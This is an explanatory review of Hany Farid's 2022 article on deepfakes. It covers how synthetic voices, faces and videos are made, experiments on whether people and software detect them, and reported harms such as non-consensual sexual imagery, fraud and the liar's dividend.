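# Hany Farid's 2022 review of deepfakes: how they are made, misused and detected

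## The article and how it says deepfakes are made

A deepfake is a recording or picture that a machine-learning system has synthesised or altered, such as a cloned voice, a portrait of someone who does not exist, or a video of a politician speaking words she never spoke. The name comes from the handle of a Reddit user who in 2017 used the then-new technique to make sexual imagery of women without their consent. Hany Farid's 33-page review in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* (2022), covers how people make deepfakes, what they use them for, and whether viewers or software can detect them. It does not cover AI-written text. Farid works in digital forensics, the examination of photographs and recordings for signs of tampering. He was at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote the review. In 2026 he returned to Dartmouth,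 where he had earlier taught for twenty years, according to Dartmouth College's faculty page *Hany Farid* (updated 2026).

Farid argues that deepfakes have made the old practice of faking images widely accessible. Retouchers were already improving photographs of Lincoln and Grant in the 1860s. In 1917 two girls in an English village photographed cardboard fairies and convinced Arthur Conan Doyle. Stalin, Mao and Hitler had fallen associates airbrushed out of photographs. Farid says an ordinary person can now do what once took a Hollywood-style studio or a state, and social media spreads the result quickly and widely. He illustrates this with cases but does not try to measure it. In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (2025), he again treats the distortion of the visual record as old and attributes the added risk to how easily people can create, distribute and amplify fakes.

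Farid defines deepfakes more broadly than most, as any text, image, audio or video that a machine-learning system has synthesised automatically, so a portrait of an invented person counts. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. The definitions in 95.3% of the papers covered putting one person's identity onto another, and only 5.9% included wholly invented people (a paper could count under both). The difference matters for detection, because some methods need a real person to compare the fake with.

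### Voices and faces

A text-to-speech system works in two stages. It first turns the written words into a symbolic description of the speech's sounds, rhythm, stress and intonation. A synthesis engine then turns that description into a waveform, usually via a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. WaveNet, a DeepMind system from 2016, generates the waveform directly, which engineers had long avoided because one second of speech takes 16,000 values or more. It starts from acoustic features such as the mel spectrum, a frequency map scaled to human hearing, and computes each value from thousands of earlier ones in its own output. Using so many earlier values makes the speech realistic. With a speaker's identity as a further input, the network produces that person's voice.

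A clone requires far less recording than it used to. In 2022 Farid wrote that it usually took several hours, though he mentioned one case that took 30 minutes. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, gave 30 seconds. *Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026), a technical report from a company that makes talking avatars, gives 10 seconds.

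One of the traces Farid reports for synthetic speech is purely statistical. Benford's law says that in many natural collections of numbers, the leading digit *d* appears with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and about 5% with 9. The frequency components of human speech follow this law almost exactly, while those of synthetic speech deviate from it. The evidence comes from a small dataset, and Farid doubts that the test will work on every kind of synthetic audio.

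To explain how fake faces are made, Farid describes the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. In his account, the generator starts with random pixels, the discriminator compares them with a large database of real faces and rejects them, and the generator revises the image. This repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the image from a real face. Farid gave the Senate the same account in 2024.

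That account runs training and use together. Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Media Forensics*, set out the standard version. The generator G is a function that takes a list of random numbers *z* and returns an image G(*z*). The discriminator D takes an image and returns a score for how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts both networks against a single quantity:

E[log D(*x*)] + E[log(1 − D(G(*z*)))]

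Here *x* is a real image and E is an average over many examples. Training adjusts D's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to increase the quantity, and G's weights to decrease it. The generator therefore improves from round to round over many different images, rather than redrawing any individual face. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator turns fresh random numbers into a finished face in one pass. This is how a website such as thispersondoesnotexist.com can show a new face at every reload.

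The correction helps explain why the flaws in GAN faces are so regular. They come from the trained network, so they recur from face to face. If the system had reworked each face until it passed, the leftover errors would vary. StyleGAN, the best-known family of face generators when Farid wrote, learns from faces in a fixed alignment and reproduces that alignment, so the eyes are level and equally far apart in every picture. When Farid superimposed eight StyleGAN faces, the eyes almost coincided.

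Other traces arise because the network does not explicitly model properties such as the symmetry of a face. Earrings may not match, or the two sides of a pair of glasses may differ. A real person's corneas both reflect the same surroundings, but in a synthetic face the reflections often differ between the eyes, as do the shapes of the pupils. Farid expected these clues to fade as generators learned such properties.

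### Three ways to fake a video of someone

All three video techniques in the review start from footage or pictures of a real person. They differ in how much of that person they replace.

A lip sync replaces only the mouth. It has an ancestor from 1997, when Chris Bregler and colleagues cut film of a speaker into frames, labelled each by the sound the mouth was making, and reordered the mouths to fit new words. The machine-learning version that Farid describes used hours of video of Barack Obama and has four steps:

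1. A neural network learns to map an audio track to the outline of a mouth making those sounds.
2. The system blends mouth regions from the existing footage into a detailed image that fits the outline.
3. It pastes this mouth into real video, which it has retimed so that the head moves plausibly with the new speech (heads tend to go still in pauses).
4. It warps the jaw line to meet the new chin.

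This procedure includes no rule that certain sounds require certain mouth shapes. A speaker must close their lips to say "mother", "brother" or "parent", but lip-sync fakes sometimes leave them open on M, B and P. Software can easily find those sounds in the audio, but measuring the mouth precisely was harder, and Farid thought the check worked best with a person helping. He adds that the ears give a subtler clue. They shift slightly when the jaw moves, so in a lip-sync fake they may still be moving to the original words.

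A face swap replaces the face of the person in the original footage (A), from eyebrows to chin, with the face of another person (B). For every frame, the software synthesises an image of B with A's head pose and expression, fills in any missing skin or hair, and blends the result into the frame. The swap works best with many pictures of B and is most convincing when A already resembles B in hair, build and voice.

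Because the swap stops at the cheeks, the ears still belong to A. Farid shows a well-known fake Tom Cruise whose earlobes attach to the head differently from the real actor's. Faces in early swaps also blinked only 3.4 times a minute, compared with about 34 for people in ordinary interview footage. People mostly keep photographs in which their eyes are open, so the software had few closed eyes to learn from. Makers of face swaps soon fixed this, and by 2022 the better fakes blinked normally. Image quality also improved. In *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, Norman and Farid (2025) compare a coarse, glitchy face swap from 2019 with a 2025 one that they call "nearly flawless".

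A puppet-master deepfake uses one person's performance to control another person's whole head. The review's example is Face2Face, from 2016. It tracks both people's expressions through their videos, deforms the puppet's face to match the performer's expression (generating the inside of the mouth if the puppet's mouth was shut), and composites the new face back into the puppet's video. Farid says that head movements transfer too, though none of the steps he lists moves the head. Two years after the review, he described avatar deepfakes that animate a single photograph.

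The review describes no physical sign specific to puppet-master deepfakes. The ears are the puppet's own or a synthetic copy of them, and Farid notes that the test for a blending seam around the face does not apply. Detecting these deepfakes therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

### Mannerisms and screen light

Two of the detection methods in the review do not depend on one particular flaw in a deepfake. The more ambitious one identifies people by how they move. Software tracks a person's face through hours of genuine video and learns which movements go together. For example, one speaker raises her eyebrows on the word she is stressing, and Obama tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns.

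In *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes*, Boháček and Farid (2022) apply the method to the Ukrainian president. They collected 506 minutes of him speaking in four settings and cut the footage into overlapping ten-second clips. In each clip they measured 20 features of the face and head and 12 positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, then calculated the correlation between each of the 496 possible pairs of these 32 features. A classifier trained only on genuine clips of Zelenskyy then flagged clips whose correlations fell outside his usual pattern.

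Using facial features alone, the model detected 17.4% of the clips from three lip-sync fakes that the researchers had commissioned. Using the face and hands together raised this to 94.9%. But the test included only about three minutes of deepfake video. Most of the "impostors" were real footage of other people, so the high scores mainly show that the model can distinguish Zelenskyy from other people, such as Angela Merkel.

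Farid gives two reasons why such a model should be hard to beat. First, the movements in a face swap or a puppet master come from an impersonator, who will not reproduce all of the victim's habits, and in a lip sync the new mouth no longer moves in step with the authentic head movements. Second, mannerisms play out over 5 to 10 seconds, or 150 to 300 frames, while deepfake software produced video "one (or maybe a few) frames at a time". A program working on one frame has no information about the frame 150 places later, so it cannot make the two fit. Farid qualified this with "for now at least".

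Farid acknowledged that someone has to build a separate model for every person protected, which is practical for a few world leaders with hours of video online and for hardly anyone else. He also noted that people behave differently in a formal address than in an unscripted interview, so a model built on one may misclassify the other.

The remaining method detects deepfakes on live calls. A computer screen lights the face in front of it. If one participant shares a display that slowly changes colour, or the call software changes the screen's colour itself, a real face on the other end takes on each colour in turn. A deepfake running over the camera feed either misses the change or shows it late. Nobody needs special equipment. The review illustrates the idea with renderings of a 3D head. The method would stop working against a generator that could relight a face without a noticeable delay.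 Farid still seems to think live fakes are easier to detect, since the notes to his later interview with The CyberWire list among its topics why real-time manipulation is easier to detect than a carefully made file.

### What came after GANs

The 2022 review has one paragraph on text-driven images, about OpenAI's DALL-E. By 2024 Farid was describing a different technology, the diffusion model, as the more recent and more controllable one. Developers take billions of captioned images and corrupt each step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo the corruption. It can then start from pure noise and work towards a new image, with a text prompt steering each step. In the notation of Amerini and colleagues, a fixed process *q*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) adds a little noise at each step *t*, and the network learns the reverse, *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ). Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model trains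 without an opposing network, so training is more stable and the model is less prone to producing only a few kinds of picture, a typical GAN failure. A diffusion model also revises one image over many steps, so it fits Farid's description of GANs better than a GAN does.

Today's video generators are also mostly diffusion models, according to Pokrzywa, Quignon and colleagues (2026) in *BEACON*. These systems can make a scene from a written prompt, without original footage. WBUR (2025) described OpenAI's Sora 2, launched that September, as letting anyone with a smartphone make hyper-realistic fakes. However, *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) still attributes face swaps to GANs and to encoder-decoder networks, which compress a face and rebuild it as another.

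Video diffusion models work on a whole clip at once, which is the important change for the mannerism method. The model behind *BEACON* removes noise from 81 frames together, and every part of the clip can influence every other part. *Human Action CLIPs* (Bohacek and Farid, 2024) collected clips of 2 to 10.7 seconds from seven text-to-video systems, a range that covers the 5-to-10-second window in which mannerisms show. The description "one (or maybe a few) frames" is out of date for these generators.

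The method may still work. A model that processes the whole clip can make the movements consistent with each other, but it still needs information about how this particular person moves. Most systems that put a real individual into a generated video work from a single photograph, which does not contain that information. Pokrzywa and colleagues found that these systems keep the person's likeness and base the behaviour on the prompt and on what the model learned about people in general. The identity argument still holds for such fakes, even though the argument from time no longer does.

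The gap is closing, however, because a generator can also take a video as its reference. *BEACON* adds a short clip of the person to the photograph, and needed only about 2,000 training pairs and changes to about 1% of an existing model. *Avatar V* uses up to several minutes of someone's footage and aims to reproduce their talking rhythm, habitual small expressions and gestures, without any retraining for the individual. HeyGen calls the result "behaviorally recognizable". These are nearly the same features that the Zelenskyy model measures, including hand movements. Boháček and Farid were counting on hands being hard to fake when they predicted, four years ago, that their approach would hold "for at least a few years". Their method suits world leaders best because so much video of them exists, but that video also makes them the easiest targets for such a generator.

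HeyGen's evidence comes from comparing its avatars with those of rival generators on its own benchmark, for likeness, lip synchronisation and quality. This doesn't establish whether the avatars would get past a mannerism detector, and there is some reason to doubt that they always would. *Talk Like You* (2026), on real-time talking heads, reports that current video generators often reproduce a person's fine habits of articulation poorly, particularly around the lips.

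An October 2026 experiment suggests that changes over time mattered less to this family of detectors than Farid's argument implied. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares a suspect video with genuine footage of the same person, then retrained it on different parts of its description of the face. They scored each version by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random real video above a random fake (50% is guessing). Face shape alone reached 90.4%, and shape, expression and head movement together reached 90.6%. Tracking the measurements over time instead of averaging them over the clip added 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

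The result is only suggestive for Farid's method. *MOTIF* uses three-second windows and a different description of the face, and the researchers suspect that their software records some expression as shape. They tested face swaps, lip syncs and puppet-master fakes, but not text-to-video. Heavy compression lowered their detector's score by 4.6 points, compared with an average of 24.6 for general-purpose detectors, which supports Farid's claim that facial measurements hold up in low-quality video. Their system also avoids the drawback that worried him most, since it needs reference clips of a person but no training on that person.

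Norman and Farid do not even need reference clips. They compare the face across a video's frames and check whether its identity varies more or less than a real face's would. When they summarise the mannerism approach, they say its advantage is that the person talking is not the person the video purports to show, and they no longer mention the argument about frames.

That advantage disappears when the video isn't meant to show a specific person. Farid wrote in 2022 that identity-based techniques apply to "all forms of deep-fake videos". This was true of the three forms he had described, but his definition also covers invented people, who have no recorded habits. Bohacek and Farid therefore did not use mannerisms to detect text-to-video fakes. They converted each frame into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that links images to captions, and trained a classifier to separate real frames from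 generated ones. They labeled a video fake if the classifier judged most of its frames to be generated.

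## Tests of whether people and software can tell

Farid reviews experiments on whether people notice the traces described above and whether programs can measure them. Software mostly examines recordings after the event. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) point out that people mostly have to judge for themselves until technology can monitor every phone and video call. They add that such monitoring would create privacy problems.

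### Listeners

In the main audio experiment the review covers, Müller, Markert and Böttinger (2021) played real and synthetic speech to 200 people, who classified 80% of the samples correctly. The samples, 7,355 real and 4,919 synthetic, came from ASVspoof, a recurring contest in detecting faked speech. If people heard them in that proportion, answering "real" every time would have scored about 60%, which makes the 80% less impressive. The researchers' own detector beat the listeners, but each did well on some clips that the other got wrong.

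The review also covers how good synthetic voices sound. In the Voice Conversion Challenge, entrants make one person's speech sound like another's. Listeners in 2016 gave the best system 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness and judged 70% of samples to be the same speaker as the target. In 2018 the figures were 4.1 and 80%, and by 2020 several systems had nearly perfect ratings for matching the target speaker. WaveNet scored 4.21 in US English, against 4.55 for real speech, and 4.08 in Mandarin, against 4.21. Farid concluded that synthetic speech would soon be indistinguishable from real speech, probably in English first. The smaller gap in Mandarin doesn't obviously fit the prediction that English would be first.

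Barrington and colleagues tested this two years later. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service, ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11.1%, so the listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

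A separate group of 300 listeners heard clips one at a time, half of which were cloned, and judged whether each was AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. This is clearly better than guessing, though about a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

The 80% figure measures likeness, though people often quote it as a failure to detect AI. The detection result is 60.8%. All the speakers were strangers to the listeners, so neither number measures how well someone would do with a relative's voice. The clips were also short, about five seconds on average, and people detected clones somewhat better in longer ones. Better cloning may explain the drop from 80% correct in 2021 to about 64% here, since the earlier studies did not use the best commercial systems, but the clips and procedures differed too. The paper declares that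 Farid has a stake in a company that detects deepfakes.

### Viewers

The review's evidence on faces comes from three experiments that Nightingale and Farid published in 2022. They used 400 real faces and 400 made by StyleGAN2, and matched each synthetic face to a real one of similar age, sex, race and appearance. In the first experiment, 315 people each saw 128 faces, half of them real, and classified 48.2% correctly, about the same as guessing. White faces were the hardest to classify, especially those of men, perhaps because StyleGAN2 was trained on more of them.

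In the second experiment, 219 new participants saw examples of the flaws to look for and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy was 59.0%. In the third, 223 people rated how trustworthy each face looked, from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The difference is statistically significant but small, and smaller than the gap between women's faces (4.94) and men's (4.36). Nightingale and Farid suggest that GANs produce faces close to the average, which people tend to trust.

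The researchers had hand-picked the synthetic faces, keeping those with mostly plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws. Farid acknowledges that this made the task harder, but says a patient fraudster would do the same. This is a good answer for the 48.2% result but a weaker one for the 59.0% result, because the researchers taught people to look for flaws after discarding the faces with the most visible ones. Training might help more with unselected faces. Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports that researchers now expect dramatic improvement from structured training. Whether that conflicts with the earlier result depends a good deal on how those researchers choose the fakes.

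Viewers did better with video. Groh and colleagues (2022) tested people on 50 ten-second clips from a contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, in which unknown actors made uncontroversial statements. Individuals identified about 66% of the deepfakes. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers for each clip, the figure rose to 80%, nearly matching the contest's leading detector on the same clips. Pooling helps only when people make different mistakes, so some viewers must have noticed things that others missed.

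In another condition, people gave an answer, saw the detector's verdict and could then revise. They adjusted their response in 24% of trials, and about half of those adjustments reversed their original answer. This brought their accuracy to 73%, below that of the detector alone. People were apparently too reluctant to take its advice, at least on clips that it judged well.

Farid concludes that video is "unsurprisingly" harder for people to judge than still images. This is probably a slip, because in his own figures people did better on video (66%) than on still images (48.2%), and he has just explained that convincing video is harder to make. The two figures aren't fairly comparable anyway, because the faces were hand-picked.

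Familiarity with the speaker may also help. In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, people judged whether short statements really came from Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They were more accurate with video than with a transcript, and less accurate when the video was silent and captioned. Farid suggests that they were drawing on what they knew of the two men. Barrington and colleagues later cited accuracy of 80% and above for political speeches, with worse results for sound alone than for sound and picture together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone, though people often do no better than chance with deepfakes.

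### Viewers and newer generators

All of these experiments used fakes from before text-to-video became good. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Each watched 36 silent clips, half of them real, and could replay them freely. The generated clips came in equal numbers from three techniques, and designers had chosen the best of several attempts at each. Overall accuracy was 60%. Viewers correctly identified:

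- 79% of clips that a system had animated from a still image;
- 64% of real footage;
- 49% of real clips that a system had extended beyond the edges of the frame;
- 43% of clips made from a text prompt with Google's Veo 3.

People judged the text-to-video clips to be real more often than not. But this result rests on only six clips, and each technique used a different company's generator, so the ranking might reflect the generators as much as the techniques. The clips showed historical scenes, film-like scenes and nature, so the results are a poor guide to how well people detect fakes of a known person talking. People had particular trouble with real nature footage, judging only about 48% of it correctly.

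The researchers also report a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but their averages don't support this. Participants called about 36% of the real clips and 57% of the generated ones AI-generated, so they gave that answer slightly less than half the time. The bias seems to have been specific to nature scenes.

Results for still images are similar. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people often performed at or below chance on images, audio and text, as well as evidence that people overestimate their ability to spot fakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that this overconfidence arises because people remember the fakes they caught and never find out about most of the ones that fooled them. This hypothesis would explain why experience with fakes does so little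 to correct people's confidence, since people online don't get the feedback that Nightingale and Farid gave after every face.

### What a trained detector learns

Some detection programs measure a flaw that a researcher has already identified, such as mismatched reflections in the eyes, while others learn what to look for from labelled examples. Farid's main example of a learned detector is one that Wang and colleagues built in 2020. They started with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, and trained it further on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. The network estimates how likely each image is to be synthetic, and training adjusts its weights to bring that estimate closer to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues also blurred and compressed the training images so that the detector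 would still work on images that had undergone ordinary processing.

The detector scored above 90% in average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, and average precision combines it across the possible thresholds for flagging an image. High scores on ProGAN images were expected because the detector was trained on them. More surprisingly, it also worked on images from generators not used in its training.

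Farid thinks one shared artefact probably explains why a detector could recognise images from generators it wasn't trained on. Image generators resize pictures as they build them, which leaves a faint pattern in the pixels. A detector that has learned this pattern will recognise the output of any generator that resizes in a similar way, without having learned anything about what makes a picture fake in general. Farid cites Dong, Kumar and Liu (2022) for the finding that removing this artefact, even unintentionally, makes the detector useless. People can also deceive trained detectors deliberately.

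More generally, Amerini and colleagues explain that a trained detector compresses each image or video into a compact internal description and uses that to separate real from fake. If the training examples cover too few kinds of forgery, the description leaves out the details that would reveal a new kind. One remedy is to create more varied training examples by blending the internal descriptions of existing ones. Another is to keep retraining the detector as new fakes appear. They note that this makes a detector more complex and harder to interpret, which matters when an investigator has to explain its results.

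### Published accuracy and contest results

The reported accuracy of the video detectors in the review improved quickly. An early detector from 2017 combined a network that looked for traces of synthesis in a face with one that checked whether patches of a picture shared the same camera noise and compression. It caught 70% of synthetic faces with a 5% false-alarm rate (the share of real items wrongly labeled fake). A network that examined medium-scale features caught 90% at the same false-alarm rate, and one that looked for the seam around a pasted face caught about 95%.

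Software did much worse in the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, in which 2,116 teams competed for $1 million in prizes. The organisers gave the teams 23,654 real videos and 104,500 deepfakes made from them, then tested the entries on 4,000 unseen videos, half real and half fake. The winner was right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Groh and colleagues took their clips from this contest, so the leading detector's 80% score in their experiment was unusually high for it, and comparing people with software on those 50 clips overstates how well the software does.

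For audio, Farid reports the result of the 2021 ASVspoof contest as an equal error rate. A detector gives each clip a score, and clips that score above a chosen threshold count as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate. The best entry had an equal error rate of 15.6%, meaning it accepted 15.6% of synthetic clips as real and rejected the same share of real clips as synthetic.

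The most likely reason for the gap is that many published tests use fakes like those in the training data. Contest organisers test entrants on material they have never seen, which is closer to what a newsroom or a platform faces. Platforms also compress what people upload, and the recent experiment by Affatato and colleagues showed how much heavy compression hurts general-purpose detectors. By July 2026, Farid was saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

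### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a detector that matches its published accuracy may be of little use for screening large numbers of videos, because fakes and real videos don't usually arrive in equal numbers. The arithmetic that follows is this report's, not Farid's, but it uses the 90% and 5% figures he reports for the medium-scale network.

Suppose that it examines 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake. It catches 90 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real videos, which is 495. Of its 585 flags, only 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of videos that are fake, the share of flags that are right is

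0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of real and fake items, as in the bottom row. Under the conditions in the top row, a platform that removed every flagged video would remove mostly real ones. Using the flags to choose which videos a person checks is more defensible, since it cuts the number to check from 10,000 to 585 and misses only ten fakes.

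The 1% is an assumption, and Farid might now think it far too low for some material. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, gives his estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half the videos a detector checked were fake, its flags would be reliable and the main worry would be the videos it passed, nearly 10% of which would be fake. But this is one expert's estimate of what people watch most, which may differ a lot from everything a platform has to screen. The share is higher still among videos that someone has already found suspicious enough to send to a specialist, so a detector can be quite useful to an investigator even if it is a bad automatic filter.

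### Farid's changing confidence

After describing the face experiments, Farid's 2022 review lists clues for viewers, such as mismatched earrings and impossible backgrounds. Farid had reservations about these clues because he considered the gain from training slight, expected generators to improve, and noted that people look mostly at the eyes and mouth and so overlook the background.

In his written Senate testimony of November 2024, Farid included ten faces, five of them synthetic, and told readers that they would probably do little better than chance at telling which were which. He added that training had improved people's performance "only slightly", and that they did only slightly better with videos of people talking. The results he described for faces match those of 2022, so the main change was in how much hope he placed in the clues. For voices, he had new evidence from the experiments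 with Barrington and Cooper.

In June 2026 *The New York Times* published a profile of Farid. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), he had begun to fail his own tests and said, "I feel like I'm going blind." PYMNTS also reports that his research shows most people can no longer distinguish real photos, videos or voice recordings from AI-generated ones. That claim is too strong for voices, at least based on the 2024 results, in which listeners were often wrong but did clearly better than chance. Still, Farid has spent decades looking for the flaws in fakes, and if he can't see them, a short list of clues is unlikely to help an ordinary viewer much.

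Farid told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities when he had time to investigate. This is consistent with no longer trusting his eyes, because forensic analysis can measure things that nobody can see and combine several tests, so a fake that passes one may fail another. But the analysis takes time. According to PYMNTS, Farid put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and said that the time available to expose a fake is basically over within 20 minutes.

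## Reported cases of use and harm

Farid sorts the uses of deepfakes into ten categories and says that they do not always fall neatly into good and bad, or legal and illegal. These are the main cases he gives:

| Category | Main case in the review |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | A clone of the voice that the actor Val Kilmer had lost |
| Entertainment | A synthetic Anthony Bourdain in a documentary about his life |
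| Immortality | A video in which parents recreated their murdered son to campaign for gun safety |
| Marketing | More than 1,000 LinkedIn accounts with synthetic portraits |
| Politics | "AI Yoon", a South Korean candidate's avatar |
| Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi |
| War | A false surrender by President Zelenskyy |
| Science | Synthetic biomedical images that could support invented results |
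| Fraud | A $35 million theft using a cloned voice |
| Non-consensual sexual imagery | A $50 app that digitally undressed women |

Farid gives no example of a deepfake in two of these categories. The disinformation cases all used simpler methods, and for science he describes something dishonest researchers could do but cites no one who has done it.

Kilmer's voice clone is the most clearly beneficial case. He lost his natural voice to throat-cancer surgery in 2015, and the clone let him type a sentence and hear it in something close to that voice. In the Bourdain documentary, *Roadrunner*, a synthetic voice reads from an email that Bourdain had written to a friend. Viewers learned that the voice was artificial only after a reporter for *The New Yorker* asked the filmmaker where the recording came from. Yoon Suk-yeol's own campaign made AI Yoon, filming hours of footage of him to build an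 avatar that answered voters' questions with jokes the real candidate might not have risked. It drew millions of views, and Yoon won the 2022 presidential election by 0.8%. Some observers gave his digital strategy part of the credit, though with such a small margin many other factors could also have decided the result.

Farid also says that filmmakers used deepfakes to create younger versions of performers in *Rogue One* and *The Irishman*. This looks wrong for *Rogue One*. ILM, the studio that made its effects, describes "photoreal digital recreations" of Peter Cushing and Carrie Fisher. For Cushing, who had died, the team studied old footage, made the character with computer graphics and used motion capture of another actor. Farid's definition of a deepfake requires a machine-learning system, so these conventional effects don't meet it. The film also came out in 2016, before the word "deepfake"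 existed. *The Irishman* seems to have relied mainly on computer graphics too.

The review ends by naming three primary threats. Farid thought that non-consensual sexual imagery and the liar's dividend were already doing harm, and that fraud and disinformation would probably grow. He added that deepfakes were not then the most dangerous abuse of the internet.

### Sexual imagery

In 2019 the creator of the $50 app withdrew it soon after release because of widespread criticism, but copies quickly appeared. At that time the targets were mostly women in public life. Farid predicted in the review that anyone with even a small online presence could become a victim as the technology improved. In November 2024 he told the Senate that this had happened. He said that putting someone into a sexual image had once required thousands of pictures of them, but now required one.

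Mainstream technology contributed to this. According to the same testimony, one company openly released the first version of its general-purpose image generator without safeguards, and the company's founder said people were responsible for whether they used it ethically and legally.

The testimony also cites a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said they had been victims of non-consensual sexual imagery and 1.8% said they had made some. Farid calls this "surely a lower bound", since some victims never find out and some makers won't admit it. Those are good reasons to expect undercounting, but "surely" is a bit strong, because when only about one person in fifty reports something, even a small share of careless or mistaken answers can noticeably inflate the figure.

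Children are victims too. In 2023, AI-generated material began to appear in reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, in small but steadily increasing numbers. Total reports rose from 132,000 in 2010 to 36 million in 2023, and nearly all of that growth came before AI-generated material appeared. Farid worries that synthetic material will overwhelm a system already struggling.

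There is a strong case for putting sexual deepfakes first among the threats, and even researchers who doubt the political danger broadly accept it. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, say that most existing uses of deepfakes involve harassment and bullying, particularly sexual abuse of women through images. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, point out that a sexual deepfake can damage someone's reputation even after people have identified it as fake. Better detection would therefore do little for many victims, because they can be humiliated even when no one is deceived.

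### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend in 2019. Once people know that any recording could be fake, someone caught on a real one can deny it. Farid's example is Donald Trump, who in 2016 apologised for his remarks about women on the *Access Hollywood* tape and a year later claimed that the recording was fake.

In 2024 Farid added a case from a lawsuit against Tesla. A man had died when his self-driving car crashed, and his family relied on a 2016 recording in which Elon Musk said two Tesla models could already drive more safely than a person. Musk's lawyers replied that he was the subject of many deepfakes, but they did not show that this recording was one. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument because it would let any famous person say anything in public and then avoid responsibility for it.

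Experiments suggest why such a denial might work better on the public. In a study by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), which Farid summarises, telling people about deepfakes did not help them detect any, but made them more likely to dismiss real videos as fake. Twomey and colleagues cite a slightly more encouraging result, in which training made people better at identifying deepfakes but 9% worse at recognising real media. However, general suspicion alone does not produce the liar's dividend. People must also believe a particular denial, or at least punish the liar less because of it.

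Twomey and colleagues looked for the same suspicion outside the laboratory. They collected 4,869 tweets in English, German and French from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Putin or Zelenskyy. In much of the misinformation they found, people called real media deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders had died and that deepfakes had replaced them.

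This is good evidence that such accusations happen, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are compared with successful deepfakes. The researchers searched for tweets containing the word "deepfake", and people who share a fake video believing it is real have no reason to use that word, so the search would miss them.

Some governments have also tried to discredit legitimate video of abuses, and have made satire a crime on the pretext that it is "fake", according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022). By the autumn of 2026, distrust of real footage was a concern in American politics too. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared AI campaign advertisements would make voters doubt real content as well as believe false claims.

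Politicians have always had ways of denying things, most of which do not require deepfakes, so it is easy to mistake an ordinary denial for the liar's dividend. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. CBS News quotes President Trump suggesting at first that the missile could have been someone else's, since the United States sells Tomahawks to other countries. In that remark he disputed who had fired the missile but did not call any video fake.

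### Fraud

The first well-known theft by cloned voice took place in 2019. The head of a British energy company thought he was speaking to his boss at the German parent company and sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary, according to *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025) by the accountants' institute ICAEW. The thieves immediately moved the money to Mexico. Farid gives the loss as $243,000.

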